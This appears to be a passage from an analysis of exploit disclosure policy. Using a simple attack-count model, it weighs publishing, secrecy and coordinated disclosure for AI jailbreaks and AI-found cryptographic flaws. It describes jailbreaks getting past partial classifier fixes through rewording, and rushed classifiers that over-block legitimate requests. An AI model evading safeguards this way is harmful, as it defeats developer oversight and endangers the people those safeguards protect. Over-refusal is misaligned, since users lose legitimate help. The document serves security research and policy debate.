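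The early reassurance did not last. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported the successful attacks on a researcher's deliberately vulnerable servers. Two days later, Corvin's *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (2026) reported that hackers linked to China had used the flaws to turn firewalls into backdoors, with targets in four countries. Serious damage became public a week after the patch, and it came from a capable group that chose its targets, not from the many people sending requests.

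Kerner (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell explained* that, by then, administrators around the world had been rushing to patch. This probably prevented many break-ins, but Arghire noted that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. Firewalls can take even longer to fix because their owners often have to wait for the manufacturer to include the patch in its own update.

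## When publication does more good than harm

Publishing an exploit gives it to people who couldn't have found it themselves, but it also gives the developer a reason to fix the flaw quickly. Keeping it private avoids the first effect, but attackers may find the flaw anyway while the developer delays fixing it. A simple mathematical model can show which effect is larger in a given case. Economists and security researchers have built more elaborate models, almost all for ordinary software.

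### A simple model

Suppose a finder publishes at once, attackers then carry out a(p) attacks a month, and the developer needs T(p) months to fix the flaw. The expected number of attacks is:

cost of publishing = a(p) × T(p)

Now suppose the finder tells only the developer and never threatens to publish, so the fix takes longer, T months. Attackers rediscover the flaw at a rate of r per month, and once they have it they attack a(s) times a month:

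cost of secrecy = a(s) × [T − (1 − e^(−rT))/r]

The part in square brackets is the average number of months attackers have the flaw before the fix arrives. If attackers rediscover the flaw at a constant rate r, the chance that they have found it by month t is 1 − e^(−rt), and adding up that chance over T months gives the expression. An r of 0.5 means an average wait of two months before rediscovery, and an r of 0.1 means ten.

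The numbers in the table are invented. They are based on an assumed ten attacks a month after publication and one a month after rediscovery, because fewer people learn a method through rediscovery than through publication.

| Choice | Months to a fix | Rediscovery rate r | Expected attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 0.5 | No effect | 5 |
| Secrecy | 6 | 0.5 | 4.1 |
| Secrecy | 6 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
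| Secrecy, but attackers already have the flaw | 6 | No effect | 6 |
| Coordinated disclosure | 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Coordinated disclosure | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Coordinated disclosure works best here because few people know about the flaw and the developer still has a deadline. Publishing at once is better than secrecy only if attackers already have the flaw, would find it within about a month on average, or the developer is slow enough to fix it. At r = 0.5, secrecy becomes more harmful than immediate publication when the fix takes longer than about seven months, and at r = 0.1 when it takes longer than about a year. Schneier's complaint that companies used to ignore private reports fits the case of a slow developer.

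However, if the developer misses the deadline and the finder publishes after two months, the total at r = 0.5 is 0.7 + 5, or 5.7 attacks, more than if the finder had published on the first day. At r = 0.5, coordinated disclosure still leads to fewer attacks than secrecy on average, as long as developers miss no more than about two deadlines in three. At r = 0.1, they can miss only about one in four, because secrecy leads to fewer attacks when r is lower.

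The result depends most on a(p), but nobody knows how many attacks a published jailbreak causes. The half month assumed for a fix is at least close to the nearly three weeks Anthropic needed for Fable 5's new classifier. If publication led to two attacks a month instead of ten, there would be one attack in total, fewer than under secrecy at either rate but more than under coordinated disclosure. Hughes and colleagues found that beginners on crime forums got little from jailbroken models, which suggests that a(p) may be low for hacking help, at least from older models.

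### When there is no fix, or one attack is too many

Publication can't speed up a fix if no fix is possible. Over two years, the exploit in the example would cause 240 attacks if published, compared with 22 (at r = 0.5) or 15 (at r = 0.1) if kept secret. Without a possible fix, secrecy does less harm as long as publication increases the number of attacks at all, even if attackers are certain to find the flaw eventually.

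Most fixes for jailbreaks work only partly. Suppose a published jailbreak leads to ten attacks a month, and after half a month the developer adds a classifier that stops nine in ten. People still get one attack a month through by rewording the jailbreak, and after five months these attacks have added as much harm as the half month before the fix. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) similarly argues that one software flaw often hints at others of the same type, so attackers with AI could develop several exploits for the same target and still have one that works after a single patch. A published jailbreak is probably an even better hint, because the next version may differ by only a few words.

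A catastrophic risk changes the amount of harm at stake more than it changes the ranking of the options. Suppose publication led to 0.01 attempts at mass murder a month, secrecy led to 0.001 a month after rediscovery, and each attempt did as much harm on average as 10,000 ordinary attacks. Every harm figure in the table would be ten times higher, and the order would stay the same. But the gap between publishing and the safer version of secrecy would grow from 3.5 ordinary attacks to 35, and any other benefit of publication would have to make up that difference. The estimates would also be much harder to correct, because learning the true rate from experience would mean letting attempts at mass murder happen.

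How quickly a developer fixes a jailbreak also matters less when it exposes information about biological weapons. The fix stops the model from giving new dangerous answers, but anyone who saved an earlier one can still use it, so even a fix within hours may come too late. Saying in general terms, after the fix, that the jailbreak existed carries far less of this risk than publishing the prompt.

### The best deadline

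Ashish Arora, who had measured how disclosure speeds up patches, modelled the choice of deadline with Telang and Xu in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008). In their model, a coordinator decides how long to keep a flaw private and a company decides when to patch it. The best deadline is long enough for the company to produce a patch but short enough to make it start working on one.

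*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) sets out three conditions for a disclosure deadline to work. Attackers must not already know the flaw, the company must be able to patch it before someone else rediscovers it, and users must have time to install the patch before attackers can work out an exploit from it.

The last condition is much easier to meet when the jailbroken model runs on the developer's own computers. Every user gets the fix at the same time, and attackers can't compare the old and new versions line by line as they can with a patch. The developer can also search its records for signs that someone has already used the jailbreak, which helps with the first condition. Neither advantage applies to open-weight models.

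The argument for pressuring developers with a disclosure deadline is weaker for models than for software. Arora and colleagues note that the deadline affects the quality of a patch as well as its speed. A poor software patch may crash or leave part of the flaw open, while a rushed classifier tends to block too much. A developer can therefore satisfy the finder on time without having done the harder work of keeping the classifier from blocking legitimate requests.

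Some earlier theorists were more sceptical of disclosure in general. According to Landolt and colleagues' review, Eric Rescorla found no clear statistical evidence that finding and disclosing flaws made software substantially better. If a program has very many flaws, fixing one does little to stop an attacker who can find another. This is a serious objection to publishing jailbreaks one at a time. The best reply is Peng and colleagues' finding that one example can help a developer block many variants, though a private report would give the developer the same help.

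*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* presents another model, in which users decide whether an update is worth the trouble of installing, and a hacker can either study the update or search for an unknown flaw. Disclosure can be the best policy only when searching is easy for the hacker. As in the simple model, this is because disclosure does little added harm if attackers will find the flaw anyway.

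AI makes flaws easier to find, and Landolt and colleagues treat this as a reason to give defenders a new kind of head start rather than as a reason to publish. They argue that if attackers find flaws easily with or without disclosure, the timing of disclosure protects nobody. In their model, defenders and attackers race over each flaw. A defender must find the flaw, write a patch, test it, release it and wait for users to install it, while an attacker needs only a working exploit. If both sides receive a new AI model at the same time, the defender gains nothing and may end up worse off. If the AI developer gives it to defenders first, they can finish some of their work before attackers catch up. Mozilla, for example, used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before the model's public release.

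A panel of language models estimated how much each AI model helps attackers and defenders, so the result is better as an argument than as a forecast. Landolt and colleagues also write that the time needed to turn a patch into an exploit has fallen from days or weeks to hours, whereas *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, found no noticeable change in the time from disclosure to attack. Both can be true if few attackers are using the models' capabilities yet. Early access helps a defender who can repair the flaw. For a jailbreak, the equivalent would be to give every affected developer the method some weeks before anyone else.

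### Whether publishing AI research favours attackers

The most influential argument for caution predates chatbot jailbreaks. In February 2019, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. The company called this an experiment in responsible disclosure, a term from software security. Two master's students at Brown University then built and released their own copy to show that anyone with bad intentions could do the same. One of them also drew on software security, objecting that software researchers often delay publication by only about a month.

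In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue that neither side should assume AI research works like software security. They ask how much a publication would help attackers and defenders, compared with not publishing. Attackers gain little if they already have the knowledge, could easily discover it or couldn't apply it. Those who gain most are in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Defenders gain only if they didn't already have the knowledge, an effective solution exists, and they can get people to adopt it.

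By these standards, publishing a software flaw often helps defenders, because a patch is usually quick to write, complete and easy to distribute. Shevlane and Dafoe also give examples of flaws that are hard to fix. In one, Matt Blaze published a method in 2003 for working out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its rooms. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, and locksmiths around the world would have had to change the locks by hand. Locksmiths accused Blaze, who came from computer security, of being irresponsible.

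Shevlane and Dafoe think much AI misuse resembles the locks, because it exploits ordinary habits that people can't easily give up. Criminals once used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting employees' normally sensible trust in a familiar voice. Software that detects fake voices might help, but a company would have to monitor its calls to use it, and attackers can train their systems to avoid detection. Shevlane and Dafoe also note that the defenders are often large technology companies, which need the publication less because they are likely to discover the same things themselves. They tentatively conclude that publication will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases.

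This argument applies only partly to jailbreaks. The developer of a hosted model can distribute a fix more easily than most software companies can, but the fix is worse because the weakness is, in Shevlane and Dafoe's words, "baked into the fundamentals of the system". The developer of an open-weight model has neither a good fix nor an easy way to distribute one, so a published jailbreak is about as hard to fix as the master-key locks.

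Publishing a finished prompt can also help an unusually wide range of attackers, because using it takes almost no skill, although using the model's answer may take a great deal. That strengthens the case for leaving the prompt's exact wording out of the publication.

People who find exploits often defend publishing them by saying that someone else soon will. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ignore this and ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" They are right that if everyone uses this excuse, everyone publishes. But a researcher who knows that a rival will post the same jailbreak tomorrow would protect very few people by waiting a month, and may do more good by warning the developers today. The rule makes more sense for journals and conferences, whose decisions apply to a whole field.

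### The case against relying on secrecy

Security specialists have long distrusted systems that are safe only because outsiders don't know how they work. The legal scholar Peter Swire, whose model Shevlane and Dafoe summarise, argued that openness suits software because its flaws are hard to keep secret and knowledge of them prompts programmers to fix the code. An army, by contrast, gains little by publishing a map of its land mines, because outsiders can teach it little about where to lay them.

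Anyone with an account can search a hosted AI model for jailbreaks, so the developer can't count on keeping one secret. But outsiders can't repair the model. They can do little except report the problem and test the model again, so publication leads to fewer extra repairs than it does for open-source software, where any reader can propose a patch.

Cryptography offers the strongest precedent for openness. Experts trust a method because many people have publicly tried and failed to break it. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), welcomed AI's growing ability to break codes because the world is now choosing new ones. In the best case, the methods that survive will deserve more confidence.

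AI developers could earn trust in a safety classifier in the same way. Researchers can attack a proposed code for years before anyone depends on it, when breaking it harms nobody, but people usually attack a classifier after the model it protects is already in use. A public challenge before release would give developers more of the benefit at less risk.

The traditional case against secrecy is also mainly about how a system is designed. It gives a developer good reason to publish how its safeguards work and how often they fail, since a safeguard that fails once people understand it is weak. It gives much less reason to publish a specific prompt that still gets past them.

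### What a count of attacks leaves out

The simple model has one developer, but a jailbreak may affect several. Suppose five companies have the same flaw, each with the numbers used earlier and r = 0.5. Publishing immediately leads to 25 attacks. If the finder privately tells all five and each fixes the flaw in two months, there are about 3.7. If the finder tells only one company, waits for its fix and then publishes, the other four are unprepared and the total is about 23.7, which removes nearly all the benefit of coordinated disclosure. A finder whose NDA forbids warning the other companies can't get the total down to 3.7.

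The time to a fix isn't constant either. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) treats an organisation's repairs as a queue. When reports arrive faster than staff can handle them, the backlog grows and staff get worse at picking out the urgent ones. A deadline may then speed up one fix by delaying another, so publishing ten jailbreaks together to force quick repairs could delay some of those repairs.

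The model also assumes that the flaw already exists, so it leaves out how disclosure affects the number of future flaws. A developer that expects outsiders to test its claims in public has more reason to build good safeguards. These tests need to measure more than how often jailbreaks succeed. As Maple and colleagues point out, a developer can train an AI model to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when the request inside is harmless. The AI model then looks safer but is less useful, so they recommend reading safety scores alongside capability scores.

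Researchers also use published exploits in their work, as they did for the MLCommons benchmark. Shevlane and Dafoe leave scientific progress, economic growth and public oversight of science out of their framework, and warn against basing publication rules on it alone. Even a paper that helps attackers more than defenders could be worth publishing for these other benefits, though this is easier to accept when the exploit produces insults than when it produces instructions for making a nerve agent.

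### Announcing a weakness without the method

A finder can also announce that a flaw exists and keep the method secret. This gives attackers a hint, so it may raise r. In the earlier example, with r = 0.1 and a six-month fix, complete secrecy leads to 1.5 attacks. If the announcement doubles r to 0.2, the number rises to 2.5. If it also persuades people to finish the fix in four months, the number falls to about 1.2. The announcement is worthwhile when the faster fix prevents more attacks than the hint causes, which in this example requires a fix within about four and a half months.

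In December 2026, the US government, Anthropic and OpenAI tried a much less open approach to weaknesses in cryptography than Anthropic had taken that summer. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks, one on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and one on a weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them was easy to justify.

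The later findings do affect systems in use. On 2 December, the National Security Agency told the owners of systems that hold classified information to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand a future quantum computer. The agency cited AI companies' disclosure of discoveries affecting some current cryptography. Tsai (2026) collected the reactions in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, urged everyone to switch as soon as possible. British officials confirmed the discovery but saw "no immediate threat".

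Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

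Defenders could make good use of this. Replacement codes already existed, and the companies said the weaknesses did not affect those codes, so nobody needed the method to start switching. Speed also matters because spies already record encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, and no later fix will protect the messages already stored. The simple model leaves out this risk. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own switch forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

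The silence about algorithms did not last long in practice. On the day of the NSA's advisory, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda compared it with the agency's earlier advice. The NSA had asked organisations to look for several kinds of code, including all but two large types of elliptic curve, a common way of securing web connections, but not RSA, the other main method. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) inferred that the most common elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. Neither company has confirmed this. If he is right, defenders learned which systems to fix first, but so did attackers looking for targets.

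People without that expertise had less information to act on. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, first told people to assume that RSA and elliptic curves were both affected, then advised them instead to follow the NSA's guidance. *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026) called that guidance "not very clear". *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) reported that, a day after the joint statement, still nobody outside knew whether the findings only weakened the affected codes or broke them completely, and that increasingly dire rumours had spread in the absence of details.

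An organisation needs to know how serious a weakness is to decide how much disruption is worth accepting. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, warned that a rushed switch would cost more than a planned one and could take important systems offline. As Soghoian understands it, the experts who know how serious the weakness is have had to promise secrecy. Outsiders therefore have to trust the companies' assurance that there is no immediate threat, and they can't rule out that the NSA had already found the weaknesses and kept them for spying.

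The statement also leaves out the dates, which is a smaller omission but matters for judging the policy. Two companies made discoveries of this kind within months of each other, which suggests that r may be high. But the statement doesn't establish whether they found the same weakness or exactly how far apart the discoveries were, so outsiders can't estimate how long secrecy is likely to last. They also can't check how promptly the companies reported their findings. The dates alone probably wouldn't help an attacker much.

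The companies could perhaps prove more without revealing the method. Green explained in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that a complete attack is easy to check, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers secret keys. A company that wanted to keep its code private could instead break a test key made by outsiders. This wouldn't work for an attack that is faster than earlier ones but still too slow to run. A proof that a computer can check would help in that case, though Green notes that experts still have to confirm that it proves the right thing, and publishing it might give away the method.

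A jailbreak is harder to handle this way because defenders usually have no replacement ready. If a developer announced only that a universal jailbreak of its model existed, a bank could limit what its customer-service chatbot can do, but a rival developer would have nothing to train a classifier on. Rivals need to see the method, or at least some examples, in private. The public could make do with the kind of figures that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearinghouse to publish, plus confirmation from an independent tester.
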